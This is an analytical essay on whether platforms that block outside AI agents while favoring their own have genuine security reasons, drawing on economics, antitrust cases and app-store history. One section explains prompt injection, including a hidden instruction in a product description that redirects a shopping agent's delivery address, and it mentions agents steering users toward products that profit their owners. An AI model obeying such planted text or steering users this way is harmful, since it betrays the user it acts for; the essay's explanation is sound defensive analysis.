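# When Platforms Favor Their Own AI Agents over Outside Ones: Security Reasons, Competition and Safety

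## How agents reach a platform, and how to test a security reason

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying something, sending a message or making a booking. The industry has no settled definition. In a June 2026 survey of European rules, the law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents perceive their surroundings, decide and act, and continue after the first instruction without waiting for another. To be useful to an ordinary person, an agent has to go through services that belong to someone else, such as a phone's operating system, a shop, a messaging service or a bank. A platform is a service or operating system that other firms must go through to reach its users. Several companies that own platforms now run their own agents on them, and block, limit or charge for agents that other firms make. They often give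 security as the reason.

Access to platforms mattered little in practice while agents could not finish the tasks people gave them. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write that this changed in late 2025, and argue that the bottleneck since then has been getting permission from other companies.

### One grocery order, two agents

In February 2026 Google announced, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*, that its assistant Gemini would carry out tasks inside other companies' apps on certain Pixel and Samsung phones. For example, a user holds down the power button and asks for milk and eggs. Gemini opens the grocery app in a virtual window and adds them to the cart while the user does something else. Google's cloud servers process the window's contents, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel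 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. The user then places the order herself, because Google does not let Gemini press the final button, as Android Authority reported. Gemini relies on a permission to read and operate the screens of other apps, which Google describes in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

Gemini is an in-house agent on these phones, meaning that the platform's owner makes or controls it. Suppose the same user prefers an outside agent, one that another firm makes and that needs access to the platform to work. The power button opens Gemini by default, so she has to find and open the other app. That app cannot call the functions that the grocery app offers to assistants, because Android reserves the necessary permission for authorized system assistants. It also cannot use Android's accessibility service, an interface that lets screen readers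 and similar tools read and operate other apps, because Google Play's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* forbids ordinary apps to plan and carry out actions through it on their own. If the agent uses the shop's website instead, that site is a second platform and may block it. Gemini may also have more information to work with. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes plans to let it work from whatever is on the screen, or find a class syllabus in Gmail and put the books in a cart.

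At each of these points, a platform can engage in self-preferencing, which means treating its own product better than comparable products of other firms that depend on it. This matters commercially as well as technically. In *The Intelligent OS*, a Google post for app developers, McCullough (2026) wrote that success is shifting from getting users to open an app to fulfilling their tasks. The shop then reaches its customer through whoever runs the agent.

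Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a gatekeeper is a large company that the European Commission has designated because it runs an important gateway between businesses and users and holds an entrenched position. The Act's thresholds include at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. Its express ban on self-preferencing covers only ranking, indexing and crawling. A separate duty concerns interoperability, the ability of outside software to use a platform's functions and data as the platform's own software does.

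### Three routes in

An API is a documented interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. A shop's API might accept a product, a quantity and a delivery address, and return a confirmation. The agent's developer normally registers, accepts the shop's terms and receives a key that accompanies every request. The shop therefore knows which firm is calling, decides which actions the API offers, and can slow, charge for or cancel one firm's access without affecting anyone else's. The agent receives only what the shop sends back. This makes the route orderly but not harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an API can expose high-impact operations too.

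Operating-system functions work in a similar way, except that the agent reaches the app through the phone. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes the steps on Android. A developer chooses and marks the functions an app will offer, such as adding items to a shopping list. A software library writes them into a file, which Android indexes. An agent with the right permission searches the index, picks a function, fills in the details and runs it on the phone. Android controls who may call these functions, and an app without the permission can call only its own. A developer who wants Gemini to use an app's functions must also register the app with Google, in a program still in preview.

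Screen automation needs no such cooperation. The agent reads the screen, as a picture or as a structured description of its text and buttons, and imitates a user's taps and clicks. It can reach almost any software, but it is less precise, because a shifted layout or a sudden notification can change what a click does. OpenAI's early Computer-Using Agent completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test in real desktop applications, and OpenAI considered that too unreliable for running an operating system without human oversight. Agents have improved greatly since then. Products also combine routes, as Gemini does by using a direct connection to an app where one exists and the screen where none does.

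On the web, an agent that uses screen automation usually works inside the user's logged-in session, either in a browser where she has already signed in or with login cookies she supplies. It can see what she can see, including past orders, addresses and messages. The shop can see that a customer's account is in use but may be unable to tell who or what is using it. It can then control access only through bot detection, its terms of service and the courts. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) supports this route because it allows interoperability without waiting for the platform, but warns that improvised access can create security holes. The platform has more control on a phone, because the operating system controls which software may read another app's screen.

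In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that an agent acting inside a user's account raises a different question from API access. The user already has the right to place an order, so the dispute is over whether she must do it by hand and who gets to decide.

The choice of route also affects the security argument. InternetUA (2026), in *Обмеження та заборони*, reported that Jeremy Barnum, the finance chief of the bank JPMorgan Chase, called it unsafe that some agents use shared credentials and read the screen to move money. The danger is real, but an agent's maker is likely to resort to these methods when no structured route is open. A platform that withholds its API can therefore push outside agents toward the cruder method and then truthfully point to its dangers.

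### Forms of restriction

The simplest restriction is a ban in the terms of service. eBay's rules, for example, forbid unauthorized agents that buy on a user's behalf. A technical block stops the software itself. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon restricted Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026 after Meta declined to remove it from the store. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon planned to do the same to agents from Google and OpenAI. Some blocks are accidental. Muse also ran into checks at Walmart, but Walmart, a Meta partner, said it had not built them to stop the agent. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) lists mistaking an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, among the ordinary causes of blocks.

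A platform can also charge for access. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data license, according to Neely's (2026) summary of press reporting in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*. Or a platform can admit outside agents but give them fewer actions, less context and slower responses, which is harder to detect than a ban. Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms often degrade access in secret, so users can't tell a policy from a fault. A still milder method is to make the in-house agent the default, which leaves the outside agent fully able to work but a few taps further away.

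Under certification, a platform admits agents that meet set conditions. Zhang and Xu's proposed conditions include the user's explicit authorization, the user's ability to revoke it, an audit trail, limits on the rate of requests and restraint in collecting data. Under their proposal, the platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but could still exclude one that failed to meet the conditions. A platform that certifies its own rivals can effectively ban them by setting conditions that only its own agent meets. This is a reason to prefer an independent certifier, if a competent one exists.

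### Why any agent is a security risk

Prompt injection is the attack that platforms have most reason to cite. An attacker plants text in a web page, message or file, and an agent mistakes it for an instruction. This works because a language model processes the user's request and the other material it reads as one body of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from the user. A product description in a grocery app could contain an instruction, invisible to the shopper, to change the delivery address. Google gives this outcome as an example, along with orders placed without confirmation and messages sent through an app's chat.

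An injected instruction is a serious risk when an agent has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can act. An attacker has little to steal if the agent has no private data, and the agent can't carry out the instruction if it can't act or send anything. A useful shopping agent needs all three properties, whoever made it. Google restricts Gemini to the apps relevant to a task and hands passwords and payments back to the user, but still warns that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". An agent's safety depends on the quality of such limits, which outsiders can measure, and the maker's name is at best a rough guide to that quality.

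### Three meanings of safety

Platforms usually mean safety in its narrowest sense, which is security against attack. An agent is safe in this sense if an outsider can't make it act against its user.

A user also needs reliable and honest service. Even an agent that no attacker has compromised can order the wrong quantity or steer her toward whatever earns its owner the most. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents under platform control to favor the platform's own products and those of advertisers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has also raised the concern that agents may steer people to products that are more profitable but less suited to their needs.

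Another concern is society's dependence on a few agents. An assistant that has learned a person's habits over years is hard to leave, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that this would give a handful of companies control over more consequential decisions for more people. Opening platforms to outside agents does not solve this problem, because some of those agents belong to companies, such as OpenAI, that want to become platforms themselves.

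A restriction can improve safety in one of these senses and reduce it in another. Admitting only the in-house agent, for example, may well remove some avenues of attack, but it also leaves users without an alternative if that agent serves them badly.

### Five questions for a security reason

A security reason is a pretext if it does not explain the restriction it is given for. Pretexts are hard to prove because, as Zhang and Xu observe, a single technical restriction can both protect users and exclude rivals. Five questions help to distinguish a pretext from a genuine security reason, but none is enough to decide a case alone.

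One test of a security reason is whether the risk is documented. An incident, a test result or a mechanism that outsiders can reproduce would count. Pattison and colleagues would allow restrictions only against concrete harms, and Hogan Lovells advises platforms to document the justifications for their limits well. Barnum's complaint about shared credentials concerns a specific practice, while a general appeal to customer trust would not. A demonstrated weakness is enough, so a platform need not wait for the first theft before acting.

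One test of a security reason is whether the rule also binds the platform's own agent. If that agent does the same thing with the same exposure, risk cannot be the whole reason for the rule. Google Play forbids ordinary apps to act autonomously through the accessibility service, while Gemini acts autonomously in other apps through a separate channel. Google could fairly answer that Gemini's virtual window is safer than the accessibility service, but that raises the question of why outside agents may not use the same window. In February 2026, 9to5Google's *Google details MCP-like 'AppFunctions' that let Gemini use Android apps* reported, Google described a screen-automation framework for "AI agents and assistants" in general, so the terms on which others can use it matter a good deal.

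One test of a security reason is whether a milder measure would work. The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets gatekeepers protect the integrity of an operating system only with "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures. A shop worried about unwanted purchases could require the user to press the final button, as Google does with Gemini. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a newer option for sites worried about one abusive customer behind a shared agent, an identifier that lets the site act against that account without affecting the agent's other users. Milder measures cost money to run, and they may not be enough for some actions, such as large bank transfers.

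One test of a security reason is whether the rule arrived with the platform's own product. Google Play (2025) announced its wording on autonomous actions in October 2025, effective 28 January 2026, and Google presented Gemini's app automation four weeks after that date. This timing is by itself weak evidence that Google meant to favor its own agent. Google described the wording as a clarification of existing rules, and the same advance in AI that made Gemini's feature possible also made autonomous apps a more pressing danger. Timing is stronger evidence when a platform first invited outside agents in and then shut them out once it had a competing agent of its own.

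A security objection is doubtful if the platform drops it once the agent's maker pays a fee. Payment does not make an agent harder to hijack, so if payment alone gets the agent admitted, security was not the reason for keeping it out. This reasoning does not apply to a fee that covers the cost of inspection, extra server load or insurance against losses. One would expect such a fee to track those costs and to come with conditions that an unsafe agent could not meet, however much its maker paid.

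## When a platform gains by shutting out a safer agent

A platform that refuses an outside agent may be protecting its users, its income or both, and its incentives can help show which. Economists have studied such incentives for decades, mostly in telephone networks, operating systems and online shops. Much of their work applies to agents, but most of it leaves out the harm an unsafe product can do.

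### The case for trusting the platform

A platform usually loses something when an agent harms its users. A shop has to refund fraudulent orders, a phone maker has to answer the support calls, and either may lose customers. Good agents make the platform more useful, which lets it charge more or attract more people. A company with both motives has reason to admit safe, useful agents and refuse bad ones even if no law requires it. Apple makes a version of this argument about operating systems.

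Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, call the second motive "internalizing complementary efficiencies". A complement is a product that makes another one more valuable, as games do for a console. Suppose competing developers would supply each console owner with games worth $100, but the console maker would supply games worth only $70 if it took over the games market. Owners would then pay $30 less for the console. If the console maker gained $20 per owner from games, it would still lose $10 per owner, so it would do better to leave the developers alone. In an older form of this reasoning, the "one monopoly profit" argument, a monopolist gains nothing by also cornering the complement, because it can already collect what customers are willing to pay through the price of its main product.

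Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, applies the argument to online marketplaces and concludes from recent theory that self-preferencing is harmful only under conditions that rarely hold. Where independent sellers compete, for example, a marketplace has reason to recommend its own version of a product only if consumers benefit. In a related paper, Etro disclosed consulting work for Amazon, which is a reason to check the assumptions closely but does not refute the theorem.

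### Where the argument fails

The platform must be able to raise its own price when its complements improve. Farrell and Weiser's main counterexample is AT&T, the former US telephone monopoly. Regulators limited what it could charge for local service, so it had a reason to make money on equipment instead, by renting telephones to customers and keeping other makers' devices off the network. In 1955 it persuaded the US communications regulator that the Hush-A-Phone, a rubber cup that fitted over the handset, would harm the telephone system. A court reversed the decision. After the regulator opened the network to outside devices in 1968, AT&T required customers to connect them through protective equipment, which an internal AT&T report called "a redundant, artificial, and economic barrier".

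A messaging service or shop that charges users nothing for access is in a similar position. It can't easily raise its price of zero to capture the value of a better agent, so it earns its money elsewhere, often from advertising. Agents threaten that income. Pattison and colleagues point out that advertisements may not load when an agent fetches a page's code without opening a full browser. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) cites a similar warning from Walmart's technology chief, who urged preparation for outside agents that bypass the usual merchandising and advertising. The loss may shrink if agents start to pay for what they read, which Pattison and colleagues consider a promising source of income.

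Platforms also earn money by steering customers toward the products that pay them best. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that picks whichever product offers the shopper the most value for its price. Depending on market conditions, the assistant can help consumers and reduce the platform's profit, hurt consumers and raise that profit, or benefit both. A profit-maximizing platform would therefore block some assistants that help consumers and allow some that hurt them.

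In a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform and its sellers learned by trial and error to exploit shopping agents that favor products near the top of a list. The sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the platform ranked products by quality, but severely harmed them when it ranked products by the sellers' bids. The simulated agents follow simple rules fitted to tests of 2025 models, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. Still, a platform that sells positions in its ranking has more to lose from an agent that ignores position and serves its user than from one that takes the top result.

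A complement can also become a replacement. Farrell and Weiser give the example of Netscape, whose web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s but could eventually have let programs run without depending on Windows. Microsoft recognized the threat and set out to undermine the browser. An agent that shops, books and sends messages across many services could likewise make each service easier to replace, so a platform may refuse an agent that does it no harm today.

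Even the law can discourage openness. Farrell and Weiser observe that US firms are more likely to get into legal trouble for closing an open platform than for never opening it. Suppose a company earns $10 per customer by supplying the only application, and thinks it equally likely that open competition would earn it $6 or $12. If it could close the platform again later, it would open it to find out which. Otherwise it would stay closed, because the expected $9 is less than the $10 it already earns. Treating every later restriction on agents as evidence of bad faith can therefore discourage platforms from letting outside agents in at all.

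### A worked example

A calculation per user shows how these motives can lead a platform to wrongly admit or wrongly exclude an outside agent. Let *v* be the extra value, in dollars, that the outside agent gives a user compared with what she has now, which may be an in-house agent or doing the task by hand. Let *h_o* be the expected harm with the outside agent and *h_i* the expected harm with what she has now. The platform bears a share *s* of any harm. If it admits the outside agent, it earns a fee *f* and loses a margin *m*, for example from advertising. The fee and the margin are transfers between parties, so they cancel out for society as a whole.

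Society gains from access if *v* + *h_i* − *h_o* > 0.

The platform allows access if *f* + *s*(*h_i* − *h_o*) > *m*.

The platform's gain equals society's if the platform bears all the harm (*s* = 1) and its fee minus the lost margin equals the extra value (*f* − *m* = *v*). The argument for trusting the platform roughly assumes both conditions. The made-up numbers below show what can happen when either condition fails.

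| Case | *v* | *h_i* | *h_o* | *s* | *f* | *m* | Society | Platform | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer agent that costs the platform income | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | +2 | −4.5 | Wrongly excluded |
| Risky agent, platform bears half the harm | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Rightly excluded |
| Risky agent, platform bears a tenth | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | +0.4 | Wrongly admitted |

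In the first case, the outside agent is safer than what users have now. Admitting it would save the platform only 50 cents of harm and reduce its margin by $5, so the platform keeps the agent out. The platform could truthfully tell the public that the agent causes an expected $2 of harm per user, which would be misleading only because it omits the $3 of harm that users already face.

The platform would admit the agent for a fee above $4.50. Because this agent reduces harm, the fee would only compensate the platform for lost business. In principle, whoever gains the $5 that the platform loses could pay the fee. But if the $5 was advertising revenue, the gain may be spread over thousands of sellers who have no part in the negotiation. Farrell and Weiser add that a developer who expects the platform to take most of the gain may never build the product.

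In the other two cases, users now do the task by hand with negligible risk. The outside agent is worth $4 to them but causes $6 of expected harm, so society is better off without it. The platform would collect a $1 fee for letting the agent in. If it bears half the harm, it expects to pay $3 and refuses. If it bears a tenth, it expects to pay only 60 cents and lets the agent in. The platform then screens too little, even though it has no competing agent and no margin to protect. With these numbers, it admits the agent whenever its share of the harm is below one sixth.

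Making the platform more liable would correct the wrongful admission but do almost nothing about the wrongful exclusion. Even if the platform had to pay for all the harm in the first case, admitting the safer agent would still cost it $4. Full liability can also make a platform too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. With the same $1 fee, it would refuse an agent that was worth $4 to users and caused $2 of expected harm.

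### Bans on selling and bans on favoritism

If a platform's own product gives it a reason to exclude others, a regulator could forbid it to offer that product. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, model a platform that runs a marketplace and also sells there. They find that banning this dual role can leave consumers and society worse off, even if the platform would otherwise copy other sellers' products and favor its own. In the scenarios they consider most realistic, preventing the copying and favoritism works better than banning the dual role. For agents, this suggests letting the owner of a phone platform offer an assistant while requiring it to treat outside assistants equally. But the comparison is incomplete because an agent, unlike a product sold on a marketplace, often needs access to the customer's account.

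A ban on favoritism has side effects. *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a single platform that sets a commission and decides how visible each seller is, while outside sellers join only if they expect to cover their costs. The platform uses visibility to limit the number of sellers that compete with its own products. If the law forbids this, the platform raises its commission instead, and prices rise. The ban tends to help when the platform sells little itself, because the commission rises only modestly and more sellers join. But if the platform sells a lot, the ban tends to hurt, because the commission can rise so far that fewer sellers remain than before.

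A platform barred from favoring its own agent could similarly raise the price of access for outside agents, so a rule on equal treatment may also need a rule on fees. The model does not include security costs, so it can't show how much of an access fee they would justify.

### The French advertising remedy

In *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, Decarolis and Li study a platform that favors its own service in a neighboring market. Sellers need the platform to reach buyers, and they need a second service, such as payment or delivery, which they can get from the platform or a competitor. The sellers choose and pay for this service, but its quality affects the buyers too. The platform can make its own service relatively more attractive by slightly reducing the value of competing services to sellers.

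Let *β* be how much more sellers value the platform's service than competing ones, and *t* the strength of sellers' individual tastes. The platform then charges *t* + *β*/3 for its service, and competitors charge *t* − *β*/3. Degrading the competition raises *β*, so the platform can charge more for its service and still win more sellers. But it also has to lower the price of its main product to keep sellers who would otherwise leave. Decarolis and Li show that degrading the competition is profitable whenever *β* > −2*t*, which includes many cases where the platform's service is worse. By their formula for market shares, only one seller in six uses the platform's service at that threshold.

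Sellers gain in the short run whenever the practice is profitable, because the main product becomes cheaper. Buyers lose if they preferred the competing services. If the competitors eventually leave the market, sellers generally lose too, and so do buyers when they benefit from having many sellers. Short-run benefits are therefore weak evidence that exclusion is harmless.

Decarolis and Li apply the model to a French case. In June 2021 the French competition authority fined Google €220 million for favoring its own advertising tools. One manages the advertising space on a publisher's website. Another, called a supply-side platform, auctions that space to advertisers. Google promised to give competing supply-side platforms the same auction data as its own from June 2022. The authority expected publishers and advertisers to benefit.

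Instead, average advertising revenue on 50 popular websites fell by about 57% in France after the change, between January 2022 and January 2023, compared with 11% in other countries. The number of advertisers per site fell by about 50%, compared with 22% elsewhere. Decarolis and Li also compared France with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the deadline, and the two diverged sharply after it.

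Decarolis and Li attribute the result to a remedy that covered only one side of the market. It made competing tools more attractive to publishers, but Google's buying tools still worked poorly with those tools, and advertisers got about ten times more value from publishers who used Google's technology. Publishers therefore moved to tools that advertisers were reluctant to use. Decarolis and Li estimate that the combined welfare of publishers and advertisers fell by 0.15%. The overall effect would have been positive if the remedy had also closed just over 0.30% of the quality gap on the advertisers' side. Separating Google's auction tool from the company would have required closing more than 5.49% of that gap to have a positive effect.

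The welfare loss is much smaller than the fall in revenue, probably in part because the model's welfare measure includes what both groups could gain outside this market. The measure also leaves out readers. The comparison covers only one country for about half a year after the change, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

For agents, the case is a reason not to open only one of the access points that a task depends on. A law might let an outside agent operate other apps on a phone, but users would gain little if the apps worked properly only with the in-house agent. They might even be worse off if they switched to an agent that shops kept rejecting. The model has no term for security, though, and covers the gradual degradation of competing services, so it can't be used to decide when an outright refusal is justified.

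### Measuring equal treatment

Enforcing equal treatment requires a way to tell favoritism from merit, because a platform's own product may deserve its prominent place if people like it better. Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, borrows a definition from research on fair algorithms. By this definition, a ranking is free of favoritism if ownership affects a product's position only through an accurate prediction of how users would respond to it in each position. Two products with the same prediction, in the same competition, must therefore have the same chance of a given place, whoever owns them.

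In one of Haupt's examples, shoppers click on the platform's own products 12% of the time when these hold the top position, and on outside products 10% of the time. The difference alone proves nothing, but the platform could test it by placing offers with equal predictions in the top position at random. If the gap then disappeared, the 12% would count as merit.

Haupt turns this into a three-step test. The platform first keeps features that mainly reveal ownership, such as "shipped by us", from affecting the ranking directly, though they may still inform the prediction. It then checks the predictions by randomizing the ranking for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%. Finally, it shows that it follows its declared ranking rule across the whole service.

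The definition also covers an agent's choice of which shops to visit and which items to put in a cart. However, it measures success by clicks or purchases, so it counts a bad purchase as a success even when an agent steered the user into it. It also does not cover outside agents that the platform never admits. A version for access decisions could replace predicted purchases with measured risk. The platform would then have to treat equally risky agents alike, whoever made them, but could still refuse a riskier one. This would require credibly measuring the in-house agent's risk as well.

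### How exclusion changes the risks

The worked example treats the two levels of harm as fixed, but a platform's decision can change both. In the first case, the outside agent causes $2 of expected harm when it has proper access, and the in-house agent causes $3. Suppose the platform withholds access, and 40% of the outside agent's users keep using it through screen automation, which raises its expected harm to $5, while the rest switch to the in-house agent. Average harm is then 0.6 × $3 + 0.4 × $5 = $3.80, which is more than either agent causes when the outside agent has proper access. The platform can avoid this result only if it can also block screen automation.

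The threat of exclusion also affects how safe outside agents become. In Zhang and Xu's model, an agent's maker must spend money on adapting to a platform and complying with its rules before knowing how the platform will treat the agent. If the platform can later block the agent or demand most of the gain, the maker spends less. But if access is guaranteed, the maker invests too little in preventing harm, because it does not pay for all the harm to the platform and to other people. These two problems are the economic argument for making access conditional on safety. Zhang and Xu's simulations support it for the values they chose, which they do not offer as estimates for any real platform.

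Exclusion can also weaken the pressure on the in-house agent to improve, since dissatisfied users can't switch to an outside one. But Decarolis and Li argue that a dominant company that expects to profit from favoring its own service has a strong reason to invest in its quality. They contrast Amazon, which built its own delivery network, with the shopping platform Temu, which relied on outside carriers and had trouble delivering on time. However, customers notice when a parcel is late, but few can tell whether an agent resists prompt injection, so neither competition nor the hope of future profit will do much for security unless someone tests the agents and publishes the results.

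When everyone uses the same agent, everyone is exposed to the same flaw. If a million people use one agent, and it has a 1% chance each year of a serious compromise that affects all its users, the expected number of victims is 10,000 a year. If those people are split evenly among ten such agents that fail independently, the expected number is still 10,000. The chance of at least one incident rises to almost 10%, but a failure that hits all million users at once becomes practically impossible. Smaller, more frequent incidents are easier to handle than a very large one if the large one would overwhelm banks or support staff.

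This advantage depends on the agents failing independently. If all ten run on the same underlying model, one malicious text may work against all of them. With a single in-house agent, the owner can also fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas ten makers may fix it at different speeds.

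## App stores: what two decades of review showed about security and control

Phone makers decided which outside software could reach their users long before AI agents existed. Apple opened the App Store in 2008 and made it the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. Android has an official store, Google Play, but also lets users install apps from other stores or from websites, which is called sideloading. Apple and Google both defend their control partly on security grounds, and courts, regulators and researchers have had years to examine that defense.

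### What the store does and what the phone does

A developer who wants to publish an iPhone app registers with Apple, receives a digital certificate and signs the app with it. The signature lets Apple trace the app to its maker, and the phone won't run code without a valid one. Automated tools then scan the app for known malware. A human reviewer tries it out, compares it with its description and considers whether it needs the permissions it requests. The reviewer may reject a tic-tac-toe game that requests health data, for example. After installation, the app runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it can't reach the camera or other apps' data unless the user agrees.

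The store performs only the scan before release and the human review. The operating system enforces the sandbox and checks the signature, and it can do both for an app from any source. A platform that allows other stores therefore keeps much of its protection.

The store's review mainly guards against deception. A sandbox stops an app from opening a user's photos without permission, but a fake dating app can request access and then encrypt the photos for ransom. The operating system cannot detect that the user misjudged the app. A reviewer who compares the app with its description might notice the deception.

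Reviewers also make mistakes. According to evidence in the lawsuit between Epic Games and Apple, Apple had about 500 human reviewers, and its former head of app review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015. Some apps behave well during review and change afterwards. Stores often publish the large numbers of apps they reject, but these don't measure accuracy, because a store can reject good apps and approve bad ones.

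A company can also review apps without owning the only store. On Mac computers, Apple scans an app automatically and returns it to the developer, who can then offer it on any website. Apple calls this notarization. It could add a human reviewer to this process, at some cost.

### Unwanted apps in official and other stores

The most detailed public comparison covers Android. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from June to September 2019, covering 12 million devices whose owners ran a security company's software and had agreed to share data. The researchers could often see from the records which program had installed an app, so they could trace 412 million installs to a store, a browser or some other source. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Unwanted apps included malware, such as programs that steal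 bank details, and lesser nuisances, such as aggressive advertising software.

| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Software preinstalled by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

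By the last column, alternative stores were about five times as risky as Google Play, but that column counts each app file once, however many people installed it. Dividing each source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs gives 1.8 for alternative stores and 0.8 for Google Play, so a typical install from an alternative store was a little over twice as risky as one from Google Play. Google Play still delivered two thirds of all unwanted installs because almost everyone used it.

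Alternative stores varied widely around their average. Of the files from Amazon's store, 0.7% were unwanted, as were 0.9% from the phone maker Vivo's, close to Google's figure. The share was 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% for Huawei's. Vivo and Huawei both ran stores for their own phones, so making the phone did not guarantee careful screening. Preinstalled software did even worse relative to its size, with a share of unwanted installs about 15 times its share of all installs. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that phone makers and carriers were paid to install apps. Many of the preinstalled programs that installed apps had system privileges, and neither users nor security tools could easily remove them.

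These figures can't show how much of the difference review caused. People who use alternative stores may be looking for pirated games or live where Google Play is unavailable, and they might run into more bad apps under any system. The researchers also treated files that the antivirus service had never seen as harmless, which may make obscure stores look safer than they are. Most of the common families of unwanted software were nuisance adware, so the totals are weak evidence about theft.

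Google gave a newer figure in August 2025, saying it had found over 50 times more malware from apps sideloaded from the internet than on Google Play. This supports the same ranking, but Google has a stake in the result, and the figure leaves the same question about users open. Google cited it to support a plan to verify developers' identities wherever they distribute their apps, a safeguard that does not depend on one store having a monopoly.

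### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 for barring other app stores from the iPhone and requiring developers to use Apple's payment system for digital purchases. Epic called Apple's security argument for these restrictions a pretext.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely rejected that charge in 2021. She distinguished narrow security, meaning protection against malware, from broad security, which also includes privacy, reliability and freedom from offensive content. She found that Apple's control of distribution improved both, mainly because human review stops apps that trick people. With more stores, a malicious app would have more chances to get past a careless reviewer.

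She also found that review could be largely separate from distribution, since Apple could check an app and then let the developer sell it elsewhere. Epic still lost on this point because it had to prove that such an alternative would work about as well without costing Apple much more. The judgment therefore shows that Apple's reason was genuine, but not that it required an exclusive store. Constantine Cannon's *An Epic Fail or an Epic Win for Tech Antitrust?*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the court found substantial harm to developers and might have ruled differently with better evidence of harm to consumers.

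Epic did win on a narrower point, and the judge ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying. The order survived appeal, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's challenge. Apple then introduced a commission of 12% to 27% on purchases made through these links and restricted their placement, design and wording, as IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) recounts.

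Apple's standard commission inside an app was 30%. On a $10 purchase, a developer who used a link owed Apple $2.70 instead of $3.00 and still had to pay someone else to process the card. If processing cost 30 cents or more, the developer saved nothing by using the link.

In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt for violating the order. Her ruling also covered the warning that customers saw when they followed a link. In internal messages, employees chose words for it because they sounded scary, and one remarked that executives would love the result. A warning about an unfamiliar payment page can protect people from fraud, but these messages suggest that Apple was designing this one to keep customers from leaving. That makes the episode much better evidence of pretext than anything Epic had shown about app review.

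An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but told the judge to reconsider what commission Apple may charge (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear one question, whether a court may punish a party for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue (US Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Oral argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027 (US Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan refused in August 2026 to pause the lower court's work in the meantime. A win for Apple could undo the contempt ruling, but it would not decide whether an exclusive store is necessary for security.

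### Parental-control apps

In September 2018 Apple released Screen Time, a built-in tool that lets parents limit a child's phone use. In April 2019 an analysis by The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower found that over the previous year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular outside apps for the same purpose.

Apple replied that the apps relied on mobile device management, a technology that companies use to control their employees' phones. This technology can reveal a device's location, installed apps and browsing history, and giving a small app developer that much access to a child's phone is a privacy risk. Apple also said it had tightened its rules on mobile device management in mid-2017, a year before it announced Screen Time.

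But Apple had approved some of these apps repeatedly while they used the technology. In June 2019, after weeks of bad publicity, it allowed parental-control apps to use device management again if they did not sell or disclose the data. In 2021 it announced an interface that gave outside developers some of Screen Time's functions. Both measures addressed the privacy risk without removing the apps, and Apple could have tried either one first. In 2020 Russia's competition authority, acting on a complaint from the security company Kaspersky, ruled that Apple had abused its dominant position, and it later fined Apple about $12 million.

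Apple identified a serious danger and may well have been sincere about it, but its removals hurt the competitors of its new product more than the danger required. This makes the case hard to classify as either an honest or a dishonest use of security reasons.

### The tracking prompt

European authorities reached a similar view of App Tracking Transparency, a privacy feature that Apple introduced in April 2021. Before an app can track a user across other companies' apps and websites, it must show a prompt in Apple's wording that includes the option "Ask App Not to Track". Apple's own advertising service used a different prompt with gentler wording. Apple argued that its service did not track people in this sense because it used only data from Apple's own products.

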